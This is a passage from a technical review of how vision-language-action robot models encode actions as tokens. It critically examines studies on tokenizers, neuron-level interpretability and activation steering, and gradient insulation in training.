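so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 54 percentage points. If the two models were equally good, chance would split 27 successes at least this unevenly about 3.7% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. That would be fair evidence for a single planned comparison. But this was one of five tasks, and the paper singles it out. Among five tasks on which the models were equally good, the chance of at least one gap this unlikely would be up to 17%.

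The paper also reports that the digit model did better on every task, which makes pure luck less plausible. But the trials measure only how much one trained model's results vary. The comparison seems to rest on one training run per encoding, and a second run with the same tokens might have given a different score.

It is also unclear what the two percentages measure. The paper calls them success rates, as does its lead author, Hancock, in the blog post *From Vision-Language Models to Robot Control*. But they come from an analysis of the models' written plans, which checks only whether the plan names the right object.

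This matters because both models write their plans in ordinary words. To name the right object, the model has to recognise Ash Ketchum before it produces any action tokens. The prompt for the movements doesn't include the user's instruction, so if the plan is "move to the carrot", the reserved tokens only have to express how to reach a carrot. The simple tasks suggest that both models can do that. If a model names the wrong object, the error is already in its written plan, so a gap between its knowledge and its action tokens can't be the cause.

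If the percentages do describe plans, they suggest that learning to write R2 instead of 2 changed the shared weights enough to make the model worse at planning in English, which is not what the paper concludes. If they describe complete pickups, part of the gap could arise in the movement step, for instance when a plan only repeats "item above Ash Ketchum" and leaves the recognition to that step. Giving each model the other's plans would show where the gap arises.

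The test may also be weak evidence of whether either model recognised the character, because the right answer was always a carrot or an eggplant. If those were the only two objects on the table, picking one at random would give a correct plan half the time, and 18 out of 30 is not clearly better than that.

### Probabilities before training

*Actions as Language* also measured the log-probability that Gemma 3 assigned to each kind of action string before any robot training. A string's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Strings with digits scored much higher than strings with reserved tokens. The paper interprets this to mean that robot data written in digits are closer to what the model has already learned, so training has to change the model less.

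The direction of the result was certain in advance, because the team chose the reserved tokens for being the least likely in the vocabulary. The gap in loss can also exaggerate the difference in gradient. Suppose the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.5 and the correct reserved token a probability of one in a billion. The loss, −log p, is 0.7 for the digit and 20.7 for the reserved token, or 30 times as much. But the gradient on the correct token's score is p − 1, which is −0.5 for the digit and almost exactly −1 for the reserved token, only twice as large.

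An unlikely token therefore needs more training steps before the model predicts it well, but it doesn't cause enormous changes at each step. How much the model forgets depends on which weights training can change. In this experiment only the LoRA matrices could change, and the benchmarks show little extra forgetting.

The reserved-token model also learned the simple tasks through LoRA, so unfamiliar tokens don't always require full fine-tuning.

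### How far the result reaches

The reserved tokens had no earlier meaning, unlike many of the tokens that OpenVLA and FAST take over, so the experiment can't show how losing a token's meaning affects a model. The experiment also replaced ten tokens, while OpenVLA replaces 256 and FAST replaces over a thousand. Ten symbols that combine into decimal numbers are much easier to learn than 256 separate bins, because the rule for 0.023 also covers 0.024.

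In one respect, though, the reserved-token model may have had a harder task than OpenVLA. The paper's list of weights that received LoRA matrices includes the attention and feed-forward layers but not the token rows. If those rows stayed frozen, the model had to work with whatever vectors the unused tokens already had. The difference between the scores of two tokens is

z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j) · h,

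where *w_i* and *w_j* are their output rows. Unused tokens in tied models such as Gemma 3 tend to have similar rows, so the difference w_i − w_j is probably small, and the layers below must produce a large *h* in just the right direction to tell R2 from R3. OpenVLA could simply move the rows apart. Frozen rows evidently didn't prevent the model from learning simple tasks, but they might explain some of its weakness elsewhere.

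The most important limit is that both models were trained with LoRA. OpenVLA was trained with full fine-tuning, and nobody seems to have trained the same pair that way. The LoRA result makes it unlikely that unfamiliar tokens alone cause severe forgetting, but they might still add to the damage if every weight could change for 27 passes through the data.

### Actions with names of their own

In *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models in Actions* (2024), Szot, Mazoure and colleagues tested the choice of names for actions that already have obvious ones. They used LoRA to train LLaVA-1.5, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, to choose from a fixed list of actions. In one task, Language Rearrangement, a simulated household robot has 70 skills, such as "pick apple". In another, BabyAI, a character moves through a grid with commands such as "move left".

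One study compared three kinds of output. One version of the model wrote the action in words. Another wrote an arbitrary string of numbers, such as "5 3" for "pick apple". The third used a new output layer that scored the actions directly, without vocabulary tokens.

| Success rate (%) | Related words | New output layer | Arbitrary numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language Rearrangement | 51 | 42 | 37 |
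| BabyAI | 40 | 32 | 29 |

Words did best in both environments. They also sped up learning in Language Rearrangement, where the model was trained by trial and error. Performance there levelled off after about 20 million steps with words, compared with up to 70 million with the new output layer. More surprisingly, the numbers did worse than the new layer, even though it started from random weights. Szot and colleagues suspect that training had to repurpose what the model had already learned about the number tokens, whereas the new layer could use the model's knowledge directly from its activations.

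This is better evidence than the Ash Ketchum task that names matter, because the tests included newly phrased instructions and, in Language Rearrangement, unfamiliar houses. But Szot and colleagues measured only success at tasks. They did not ask the trained models questions about pictures, so their results can't show whether the models with arbitrary numbers had forgotten more than the others.

The words may also have helped because the action names overlap, apart from what they mean. "Pick apple" and "pick pear" share a word, so what the model learns about picking up one fruit carries over to the other. Arbitrary numbers need not overlap in this way. Swapping the names, so that "pick apple" means "open the fridge", would separate the two explanations, because the model would still write familiar words but with the wrong meanings.

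Continuous movements have no obvious words to represent them, and Szot and colleagues got their best results by taking over infrequently used tokens. A separate network learned a codebook of movements, and each code was assigned one of these tokens. On CALVIN, a simulated tabletop benchmark, this method had a 72% success rate, compared with 68% for a new layer that outputs movements directly as numbers and 28% for uniform bins. On Meta-World, another simulated benchmark, the rates were 84%, 61% and 75%, respectively.

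They then repeated the comparison with a smaller network that had no pretraining. On Meta-World, switching from direct output to learned codes raised the pretrained model's success rate from 61% to 84%, but lowered the untrained network's from 71% to 56%. They infer that a VLM can apply what it knows about sequences of words to sequences of action tokens. The networks also differ in size, so pretraining may not be what caused the opposite results. Still, taking over rare tokens didn't prevent the pretrained model from learning to act well.

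### Similar symbols for neighbouring bins

A scheme for naming bins can also make use of their order. Lee and colleagues did this in the first MolmoAct, which gives neighbouring bins tokens with similar characters. The expected benefit follows from the way scores change in training. If one training step of size η moves only *h*, the score of token *k* changes by

η (w_k · w_y − Σ_j p_j w_k · w_j),

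where *y* is the correct token. The first term is large for any token whose row resembles that of the correct one. When the correct answer is bin 164, the score of bin 165 therefore rises too, provided the two rows are similar. The model can learn roughly where to move before it learns the exact distance.

That proviso is the weak point, because a language model receives token ids, not the characters behind them. Two tokens with similar characters have similar rows only if the model's earlier training made them similar, for instance because the tokens appeared in the same kinds of text. Lee and colleagues don't report how similar the rows were, although measuring this would take minutes.

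A better test than the comparison with GR00T N1.5 would be to train MolmoAct twice, once with the ordered tokens and once with the same 256 tokens shuffled, and compare the two versions' success at robot tasks and their answers to questions.

### Codes that predict the instruction

The tokens compared so far differ mainly in their names. A tokenizer also determines which movements share a token, and this grouping can matter even if the names are equally meaningless. Li and colleagues found that action tokens lose information about the verb in an instruction, so they built a tokenizer called SALT to keep more of it.

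SALT compresses eight timesteps of movement into seven codes, each from its own codebook of 256. An ordinary tokenizer of this kind learns its codes by trying to reconstruct the movement from them. SALT adds another goal. The team feeds the codes for a whole recording to a frozen language model, which has to write the instruction that the robot was following. The total loss is

L = L_recon + L_VQ + λ L_align,

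where L_recon penalises errors in the reconstructed movement, L_VQ keeps the codebook stable, and L_align is the language model's loss on the words of the instruction. The language model's weights stay fixed, so only the codes can improve. Once the tokenizer is ready, the team discards that language model and trains the robot policy as usual.

Each policy started from the same small VLM, with a 0.5-billion-parameter language model, and trained on BridgeData V2 for 15,000 steps. Only the tokenizer differed. The tests used four simulated tasks with 24 trials each.

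| Success rate (%) | FAST | Same tokenizer without the language goal | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the spoon on the towel | 54.2 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Put the carrot on the plate | 29.2 | 45.8 | 62.5 |
| Stack the green block on the yellow one | 20.8 | 33.3 | 70.8 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 20.8 | 33.3 | 79.2 |
| Average | 31.2 | 42.7 | 71.9 |

The language goal raised the success rate by 29 percentage points. With 96 trials per policy, the 95% interval runs from about 16 to 43 points, so this result is much more certain than the one for Ash Ketchum. More precise movements can't explain the gain, because SALT reconstructed movements slightly less accurately than the version without the language goal.

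Some of SALT's codes came to represent recognisable kinds of action. For one code, 98% of uses came from recordings whose instruction said "flip". Another appeared mostly with "turn", but also with the instruction "lever vertical to front", which describes the same motion without that verb. Without the language goal, the same movements were mostly assigned to codes shared across many verbs.

It is less clear why this helps a robot put a carrot on a plate. All four test tasks use the pick-and-place movements that dominate the training data, and none involves flipping or turning. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established how the more meaningful codes improve the policy. The policy may do better because codes that predict the instruction are also easier to predict from it.

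SALT also doesn't show what happens to inherited concepts. Its action tokens' input embeddings were newly initialized, so they carried no old meanings, and SALT didn't test what the VLM still knew after robot training. The gain could come entirely from learning the robot data better.

### What makes tokens easy to learn

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ActionCodec*, looked more broadly for the properties that make action tokens easy to learn. Let *C* be the tokens for a chunk of movement, *V* the camera images and *L* the instruction. The uncertainty about the tokens that remains once the model has seen the images and the instruction is

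H(C | V, L) = H(C) − I(C; V, L).

Here H(C) is the total uncertainty about the tokens, and I(C; V, L) is how much of that uncertainty the images and the instruction remove. No model's average training loss can fall below H(C | V, L). A tokenizer can lower this limit by drawing fewer distinctions between movements, or by drawing distinctions that are predictable from the images and the instruction. SALT's language goal plausibly lowers it in the second way.

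Dong and colleagues also measured how stable the tokens are from one timestep to the next. If a robot plans 20 movements at a time, two plans made one timestep apart have 19 movements in common. The camera image also hardly changes, so the correct tokens should ideally stay almost the same. Their measure, the overlap rate, is the average share of positions at which two successive plans have the same token.

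To test the effect of overlap, they built three tokenizers with the same number of tokens and the same vocabulary size, and trained a 256-million-parameter VLM with each. After 500 training steps, the policy succeeded in 8.2% of trials with 26% overlap, 12.4% with 40%, and 33.4% with 70%. Higher overlap also gave better results at the end of training. The tokenizer with the lowest overlap reconstructed movements most accurately, so reconstruction accuracy again does not explain the difference.

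They then compared their finished tokenizer, ActionCodec, with older ones on the LIBERO benchmark. Every policy used the same 2.2-billion-parameter VLM, fully fine-tuned. The text version writes movements as lists of decimal numbers, in the format of *Actions as Language*.

| Tokenizer | Movements per chunk | Tokens per chunk | Overlap | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins (1,000 per dimension) | 8 | 56 | 38% | 53.4% |
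| Numbers as text | 8 | 312 | 34% | 49.6% |
| FAST | 20 | 24 | 19% | 90.6% |
| ActionCodec | 20 | 16 | 72% | 95.5% |

Overlap can't be the whole explanation, since FAST had the lowest overlap in the table but the second-highest success rate. The length of the token string probably also matters. When the text version had to write 20 movements at once, it needed 779 tokens and succeeded in only 20.4% of trials.

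Familiar digits gave no overall advantage here, even though *Actions as Language* implies that arbitrary tokens should do the most harm under full fine-tuning. The text version scored slightly higher than bins in three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, but much lower on the long tasks (26.4% against 50.8%). However, LIBERO mostly tests tasks that resemble the training data, and Dong and colleagues report only the robot's success. A model that writes digits might remember more about celebrities or road signs without doing any better on LIBERO.

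The same paper lists VLA-0, the plain-text model of Goyal and colleagues, at 94.7% on LIBERO, so the low score for text also doesn't mean that text is a poor way to write movements. VLA-0 writes whole numbers instead of decimals and has its own training recipe. The two text-based policies differ by 45 points, about as much as the best and worst tokenizers in the table.

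## Do action tokens and language concepts mix inside the network?

Tokenizers affect how well a policy acts, but we can't tell from success rates whether the network uses the same internal parts for words and movements. A word concept and a movement are *entangled* if the network represents both with the same neurons or activation directions, so that changing one also changes the other. To test for this, researchers can look for neurons that raise the scores of both a word such as "slow" and some action tokens, then activate those neurons artificially and measure whether the robot moves differently. In the reverse test, they would strengthen the movement's representation and check whether the model uses the word differently.

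A concept can become entangled with actions without being corrupted. It is corrupted if the model can no longer use it as before, for instance to tell a slow vehicle from a fast one. A robot that slows down on request has to link "slow" to small displacements somewhere in its network, so its builders want some entanglement. Corruption can also occur without entanglement, since action training might damage the weights used to recognise a road sign even if road signs never influence the robot's movement. Text and actions share most of the weights, so some mixing would not be surprising.

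### Reading a neuron through the vocabulary

Häon and colleagues looked for mixing in the feed-forward layers. In each block of a transformer, a feed-forward step follows the attention step and processes each position separately. For an input *x*, the feed-forward step computes an activation m_i(x) for each of several thousand neurons and outputs

FFN(x) = Σ_i m_i(x) v_i.

The value vectors *v_i* are fixed once training ends. The input determines only how much of each one goes into the sum.

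The network adds this output to a running vector, which becomes *h* after the last block. A neuron with activation *m_i* therefore changes the score of token *k* by roughly

m_i (w_k · v_i),

where *w_k* is the token's output row. Sorting the vocabulary by w_k · v_i gives a list of the tokens that the neuron promotes. For one vector in layer 14 of PaliGemma, the top of the list includes "mouse", "keyboard", "keys" and "clavier", which is French for keyboard. For one in layer 6, it consists mainly of stock-photo websites.

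A neuron could promote a word and a movement at once. If its vector has a dot product of 0.9 with the row for "slow" and 0.6 with an action token's row, an activation of 2 adds 1.8 to the word's score and 1.2 to the action token's. On a robot prompt, the software accepts only action tokens, so the neuron would directly make that movement more likely.

The formula is approximate because later layers change the running vector before the network computes scores. It is most reliable for the last layers and can be misleading for the first ones.

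### What robot training did to the vectors

Häon and colleagues compared PaliGemma with π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens. They picked ten value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers of each model and read the 30 tokens that each vector promotes most. They counted a vector as having a pattern if at least four of its 30 tokens had something in common. They called the pattern semantic if it concerned meaning, and non-semantic if a shallow rule explained it, such as words starting with the same three letters.

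The two models had both kinds of pattern at similar rates. One vector in π0-FAST promotes "tough", "strength" and "strongest", and another promotes Spanish first names such as Javier and Jorge. Häon and colleagues conclude that the inner layers are still organised by meaning even though the model has learned to output only action tokens.

However, the team read only 180 of the roughly 295,000 value vectors in each model. If half the vectors in each sample had a semantic pattern, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the models would be about plus or minus ten percentage points. A change confined to a few layers would be even harder to detect, with only ten vectors sampled per layer.

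The four-in-30 rule can also miss a partial change, since a vector could lose most of its related words and still pass. It is an especially poor measure of entanglement because it puts each vector in only one class. A list of action tokens counted as a non-semantic pattern, and if a vector had several patterns, the one with the highest-ranked token determined its class. A vector that promoted "slow" most strongly, followed by a dozen action tokens, would therefore count as semantic.

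A value vector also shows only what a neuron does when active, not what activates it. If no robot prompt activates a neuron for Spanish first names, training on actions hardly changes its value vector, but it may change the weights that determine when the neuron activates. A vector that promotes "knife" could stay the same even if a picture of a knife no longer activated its neuron.

### Action tokens in every layer

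Häon and colleagues counted how many of each vector's top 100 tokens were action tokens. In both OpenVLA and π0-FAST, action tokens made up at least a few percent of the top tokens in every layer, with the largest share in the last. The researchers infer that the models refine their predictions of movement from the first layers onwards, instead of working out the task first and the movement afterwards.

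A few percent is more than the roughly 0.8% expected by chance. OpenVLA's 256 action tokens make up 0.8% of its vocabulary, and the public FAST tokenizer's 2,048 tokens make up about the same share of PaliGemma's. But the original VLM may also have been above chance, because half of those 2,048 entries were PaliGemma's location tokens, which its layers had already learned to promote. Counting the same token ids in the original VLM would show how much robot training added.

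The token lists depend on the output rows as well as the value vectors, and training on actions changes the rows of action tokens far more than those of words. If the action tokens' rows grew longer, for example, those tokens could rise in the lists of vectors that had not changed. Reading the VLA's vectors with the VLM's old rows would separate the two causes, and so help distinguish the effect of giving tokens a new use from the effect of changing the shared weights.

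According to the paper's introduction, less than 25% of neurons are "rewired for action prediction", but the paper describes no separate count of these neurons. Its nearest measurement is the share of action tokens in the top-100 lists, which can't be converted into a share of neurons. If action tokens made up a fifth of all the lists, they could be thoroughly mixed with ordinary tokens, with every neuron promoting 20 action tokens and 80 ordinary ones, or they could be kept separate, with a fifth of the neurons promoting only action tokens.

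The team also compared π0-FAST with a copy fine-tuned further on DROID. For each token, they counted how many vectors had it among their top 100 tokens before and after fine-tuning. Nearly all the largest changes involved action tokens, some of which became much more common and others rarer. The 200 most frequent words in DROID's instructions also became somewhat more common, by a factor of 1.2 on average, although the model never had to output them. This suggests that fine-tuning an existing VLA mostly changes the model's mix of movements. The comparison is weaker evidence about the earlier step from VLM to VLA, where most of the damage to other knowledge would have occurred.

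### Activating "fast" and "slow"

A neuron can promote "slow" without any effect on speed, so Häon and colleagues also intervened. They chose a group of neurons and fixed all their activations at a constant α while the robot worked. This adds

Σ_{i in the group} (α − m_i(x)) v_i

to the layer's output.

They first applied this to an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on LIBERO's long tasks. They manually picked groups of 10 or 20 neurons that promote words for fast or slow movement, and tried values of α from 2 to 20. They ran each setting ten times on each of ten tasks. The "fast" groups produced hand movements that were 27.73% larger on average than those of the "slow" groups, and up to 148.54% larger in some settings.

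The effect size varied widely, with Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation) ranging from −0.091 to 1.419. The highest value is large, but the negative one means that in at least one setting the "fast" neurons gave slightly smaller movements than the "slow" ones. The paper reports p < 0.001 for all ten of its matched comparisons. If d was calculated from the paired differences, an effect of 0.091 could not reach that level with only 100 pairs of runs. The tests may have treated single timesteps as separate samples, although timesteps are not independent of one another.

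In another simulation, activating neurons for "up" in only the first half of the layers had almost no effect on average. The mean displacement was 0.007, compared with 0.086 for neurons in the second half and 0.098 for neurons from all layers. This fits the idea that words for movement are most closely tied to action tokens near the output.

Some of the neurons promote words and action tokens together. One of the ten vectors in one "up" group has "up" as its top token and an action token for a value of 0.428 as its second. On the real robot, one of the six "slow" vectors and one of the six "fast" vectors had FAST action tokens among their top ten. But most of the published lists contain only words. If the neurons with word-only lists influence movement, they probably do so mainly through later layers, which translate the word concept into action tokens.

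### Testing a real arm

For the tests on a real UR5 arm, Häon and colleagues fine-tuned π0-FAST on two small sets of demonstrations. In one, a person steered the arm to carry a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high level, 25 times each. In the other, the arm carried a toy seal to a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed, so this fine-tuning couldn't have taught the model which movements to call low or slow.

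The team then activated six neurons at a time with α = 10 and ran each condition ten times. Activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, and activating the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference. Häon and colleagues suggest the model may already have treated its normal movement as high and fast. Adding a word to the instruction, as in "low place penguin in basket", had a weaker effect than activating the neurons. Activating six randomly chosen neurons had hardly any effect.

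The random neurons are an important control because fixing any group of activations might disturb the arm. But the team used the same random group throughout, and another group might have had a different effect. The paper reports no random-neuron control for the OpenVLA simulations.

At each step of the speed test, the software calculated what every version of the model would do, but the arm carried out only the unmodified model's action. The comparison is fair because every version got the same images, but the test doesn't show whether the robot could finish the task at the slower speed. It also can't show which concept changed the movement, because the "slow" group included neurons for "safe" and the "fast" group included neurons for "risk".

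The experiments provide evidence that words influence movements. Häon and colleagues did not test the reverse, whether activating a movement changes the model's words. All the words they tested describe movement or, for "safe" and "risk", a manner of moving, so the results don't show that concepts such as "cup", "knife" or "traffic sign" have become tied to action tokens.

### What happened when another team tried it

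*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to OpenVLA on all four groups of LIBERO tasks, as a baseline for a controller that adjusts the activations while the robot moves. The table averages the baseline's results over the four groups.

| Activations fixed at | Success when steering height | Mean height (m) | Success when steering speed | Mean speed (cm/s) |
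|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fixed | 71.4% | 0.79 | 71.4% | 14.2 |
| 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 | 71.6% | 14.4 |
| 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 | 57.9% | 14.1 |
| 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 | 1.9% | 12.3 |

The aim was to make the arm move higher or faster. Moderate activations hardly changed mean height or speed, and strong ones lowered both while ruining the task. Averages can hide an effect, because the arm has to come down and stop to grasp things. But at the strongest setting, a measure of how far above a set height the arm stayed, and for how long, rose in two groups of tasks and fell in the other two.

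The same intervention worked better in simulated tasks based on BridgeData V2, where the strongest setting raised mean speed from 16.9 to 25.2 cm/s, though the success rate fell from 40% to about 15%.

Babu and colleagues did not repeat the earlier experiment exactly. They chose ten neurons that promote any of six direction words, including "up", "down", "left" and "right". If they used that mixed set for the fixed activations too, pushes in opposite directions may have cancelled out. They also removed neurons whose word lists mixed unrelated concepts, which may have excluded some of the most entangled ones. Still, their results show that a neuron's word list does not reliably predict what the arm will do. A drop in speed is also hard to interpret when nearly every task fails. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of neurons can conflate "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

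### Blocking the path from words to movement

Researchers can also look for a connection by blocking the attention that carries information from the instruction to the action positions. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenVLA and π0.5 in *VLA-Trace*. They let each model read its input normally, then prevented the action positions from attending to either the text or the image.

| Success rate (%) on LIBERO | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
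|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA, text blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenVLA, image blocked | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, text blocked | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, image blocked | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenVLA's action tokens evidently depend on the text positions, while π0.5's expert can usually work without them. This agrees with Häon and colleagues' view that words and movements interact throughout OpenVLA's layers. Shi and colleagues also blocked a few layers at a time and found that the information OpenVLA depends on is spread over more of the network than in π0.5.

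The zeros don't prove that OpenVLA needs the meaning of the words. Its image comes before the text, so the text positions already contain information from the image when the model outputs an action. Blocking those positions removes that information too, along with the fixed phrases around the instruction, such as "What action should the robot take to", which appeared in every training example. Blocking only the words of the instruction would be a more specific test. For π0.5, a block of that kind lowered performance by only 1.3 percentage points.

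The same paper used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how much each model's activations changed between the original VLM and the VLA. CKA checks whether inputs that were similar to one another in one model are still similar in the other. OpenVLA's average activations at text positions kept most of their structure even though the model uses action tokens, while those for images changed more. In π0.5 the text activations changed more. The OpenVLA result supports Häon and colleagues on retention, though CKA measures the broad arrangement of activations and could miss the loss of individual concepts.

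### Direction words matter more than object names

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) examines which words affect the robot's movement. Neither of its models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, generates action tokens when it runs, so the study can't confirm that words share neurons with action tokens, but it can test whether words affect movement in a different kind of VLA.

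The study took 10,000 steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: a synonym, a more general word, the opposite direction, the name of an object absent from the scene, or no text. It then used activation patching, which runs the model on the altered instruction but replaces one layer's activations with those from a run on the original instruction. If this changes the error in the predicted movement, the layer carries information about the instruction that affects the movement.

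Reversing directions or removing the instructions had a strong effect on both models, while using synonyms or naming absent objects had much less. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had about as little effect as using a synonym. This fits Häon and colleagues' results, which also come from words about movement. A word such as "left" directly constrains the robot's path, but the picture often makes an object's name unnecessary.

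Reversing a direction in GR00T N1.7 had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement but barely changed the activations' CKA, a measure of overall similarity. Such measures can therefore miss small internal changes that strongly affect what a network does.

For most of its layer-by-layer results, the study used a faster, gradient-based approximation of exact patching. The approximation closely matched exact patching for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but not for π0.5 (0.09). In several layers of π0.5, exact patching found strong effects of direction words where the approximation found almost none, so the results on where π0.5 processes its instructions are less certain. The study also compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a large error after "left" became "right" shows that the word affects the prediction, but not that the robot would have gone right.

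### When movement has its own part of the network

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a separation between concepts and movements. It studies π0.5, GR00T N1.5, two smaller VLAs (X-VLA and SmolVLA), and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements. None of these five models outputs action tokens when it runs.

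The team started with the original OpenVLA but dropped it from the main study because of its action tokens. They wanted to use sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations as combinations of a few features and rebuild them from those features. The rebuilt activations were close to the originals, but using them in any layer except the last reduced OpenVLA's success to 0%. A small error can change which bin scores highest, which then affects the movement's remaining tokens. The same fragility may explain why strong steering made OpenVLA fail its tasks in Babu and colleagues' tests.

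In their main experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded a policy's activations during one task and pasted them into the same policy during another. With π0.5, they replaced the activations in the last two layers of the action expert. The arm's movements then resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the current one in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random activations of the same size did not have this effect. On a real arm, the team moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded place, and with the pasted activations the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials. These layers seem to store a path to a particular place rather than a concept such as "block" that the arm could apply to a new scene.

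The goal can be changed in the backbone instead. With the instruction replaced by meaningless filler words, π0.5 completed the chosen task in only 12 of 150 episodes. Adding one direction, calculated from the true instruction, to the activations in an early layer of the backbone raised this to 113. With a random direction of the same size, π0.5 completed the task in 6. Similar edits worked in three of the other models. So in these VLAs, a language concept can control movement from a different part of the network, and the two need not share neurons.

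OpenVLA-OFT was the exception, succeeding in 6 of 30 episodes with filler text and 8 of 30 after the edit. It is the model most like OpenVLA, because the same Llama layers process its images, words and actions. Its language and movement may be more mixed, as Häon and colleagues' findings would suggest, but the edit could also have failed because the team chose the wrong layers or the wrong kind of change.

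As with Act2Answer's probes, information in a model's activations doesn't always influence the robot's movement, so a model may represent the instruction without using it. Linear probes identified the type of prompt with over 99% accuracy in all five models. Yet without any instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of episodes on LIBERO's object tasks, where the scene reveals the goal, and in 12% on tasks that share one scene and differ only in their goal. π0.5 completed a task in 29 of 30 episodes when told not to do it.

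Some of the paper's finer-grained evidence for separation is weaker. In the last layer of π0.5's expert, the paper identifies the 20 of 1,024 dimensions that best distinguish goals and the 15 that most affect movement, and reports almost no overlap. But two random sets of those sizes would share only 0.3 dimensions on average. Pasting in the 20 goal dimensions from another task still let most tasks succeed, and the paper takes this as a sign that goals and movements are separate. But pasting in the 15 movement dimensions also did little harm, so neither set seems to have much control on its own.

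Grant and colleagues also sorted the feed-forward neurons of π0.5's backbone by the words they promote. The share associated with verbs of motion rose from 25.8% in the first layer to 40.3% in the last. These figures aren't comparable with Häon and colleagues' results, which suggest less change, because Grant and colleagues used five categories that all relate to robot tasks. Those categories cover 97% of the neurons in the last layer, leaving almost none for unrelated concepts such as keyboards or Spanish names. The team did not sort the original PaliGemma's neurons this way, so the rise across layers may have existed before robot training.

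In a smaller comparison that does involve action tokens, the team showed the same images to OpenVLA, which outputs action tokens, and OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous values, and compared their average activations in each layer. The cosine similarity was above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15 and fell to between 0.917 and 0.938 in the last layer. Replacing action tokens with continuous outputs seems to have changed mainly the late layers, where Häon and colleagues found the most action tokens. But averaging over 50 images can hide differences between individual concepts. OpenVLA-OFT also starts from OpenVLA's weights, so the middle layers of both models had the same long training on action tokens.

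## Can training keep the knowledge while the action tokens stay?

The LoRA-trained model in *Actions as Language* kept about nine tenths of its question-answering score while writing movements in reserved tokens, so taking over tokens is not enough by itself to destroy a VLM's concepts. Other developers have tried to protect the backbone by controlling the gradients that reach it or the activations it produces. Their results help show where the damage comes from, and in the best-known method the action tokens are part of the protection.

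### Knowledge Insulation

An action expert starts with random weights. In π0, its gradients flow into the backbone from the first training step, before the expert can produce a sensible movement. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* that these gradients degrade what the backbone learned from the web. In one of their demonstrations, π0 is told to clear away a spoon and grasps a piece of trash instead.

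Their method, developed at Physical Intelligence, trains the backbone and the expert at the same time:

1. The software represents each recorded chunk of motion twice, as FAST tokens and as continuous values.
2. The backbone learns to predict the FAST tokens by next-token prediction.
3. It also trains on captions, questions about images, the positions of objects, and descriptions of what a robot should do next.
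4. The expert reads the backbone's activations through attention and learns to produce the continuous values by flow matching. It can't attend to the FAST tokens, which would give away the answer.
5. The expert's gradients stop where it reads the backbone.
6. When the robot works, only the expert produces movements.

The fifth step changes one operation. In an attention layer, the expert's output is a weighted mix of value vectors from the backbone (V_b) and from the expert itself (V_a):

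e = P_b · sg(V_b) + P_a · V_a.

The stop-gradient operator sg passes its input on unchanged but has a derivative of zero. It also applies to the backbone's keys, which help determine the attention weights P_b. Without sg, V_b would receive the gradient P_bᵀg, where *g* is the gradient that comes back through the rest of the expert. Early in training, *g* depends on the expert's random weights, so it would change the backbone in ways that have little to do with the scene.

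If training only blocked these gradients, the backbone would learn nothing about movement. Policies with a completely frozen backbone scored as low as 0% in the team's tests. The FAST tokens provide the missing training, through gradients that reach the backbone via the output layer it already uses for words. The action tokens therefore help protect the backbone from an untrained module, whereas critics of token takeover say they harm it. Plain bins also worked better than training on continuous values alone, though not as well as FAST.

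The backbone is PaliGemma, whose location tokens share ids with FAST tokens in the public openpi code. If the company's own training used the same mapping, the same 1,024 vocabulary entries represented image locations in some examples and pieces of motion in others.

### What the insulated model gained

Driess and colleagues retrained the competing methods on their own data. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to clear a table about as well. π0-FAST followed instructions well but took twice as long to finish the task. On a set of real tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the order could be due to chance. On LIBERO's long tasks, the insulated model (84.8%) did about as well as π0 (85.2%) and much better than π0-FAST (60.2%). Computing both outputs adds about 20% to the compute for each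 training step, but the faster learning more than makes up for this.

To isolate the effect of blocking the gradients, the team trained a version that differed only in letting them through. It had trouble following instructions when putting items in a drawer, but followed them well in several other tests. When the team also removed the image-and-text data, the model became clearly worse at following instructions. Some of the protection therefore comes from the data. The same was true in RT-2, where web data raised the larger model's success with unfamiliar scenes by ten points.

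These tests measure whether a robot goes for the right object, not whether its backbone can still answer questions. π0.5 learned FAST tokens alongside image-and-text data and then did badly on most question-answering benchmarks, but its low scores are weak evidence about insulation because papers disagree on whether it was insulated. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) describes its second training stage as joint training like π0's, with blocked gradients introduced only in a later variant and in π0.6. Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, list π0.5 among the insulated models.

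### Removing the action tokens

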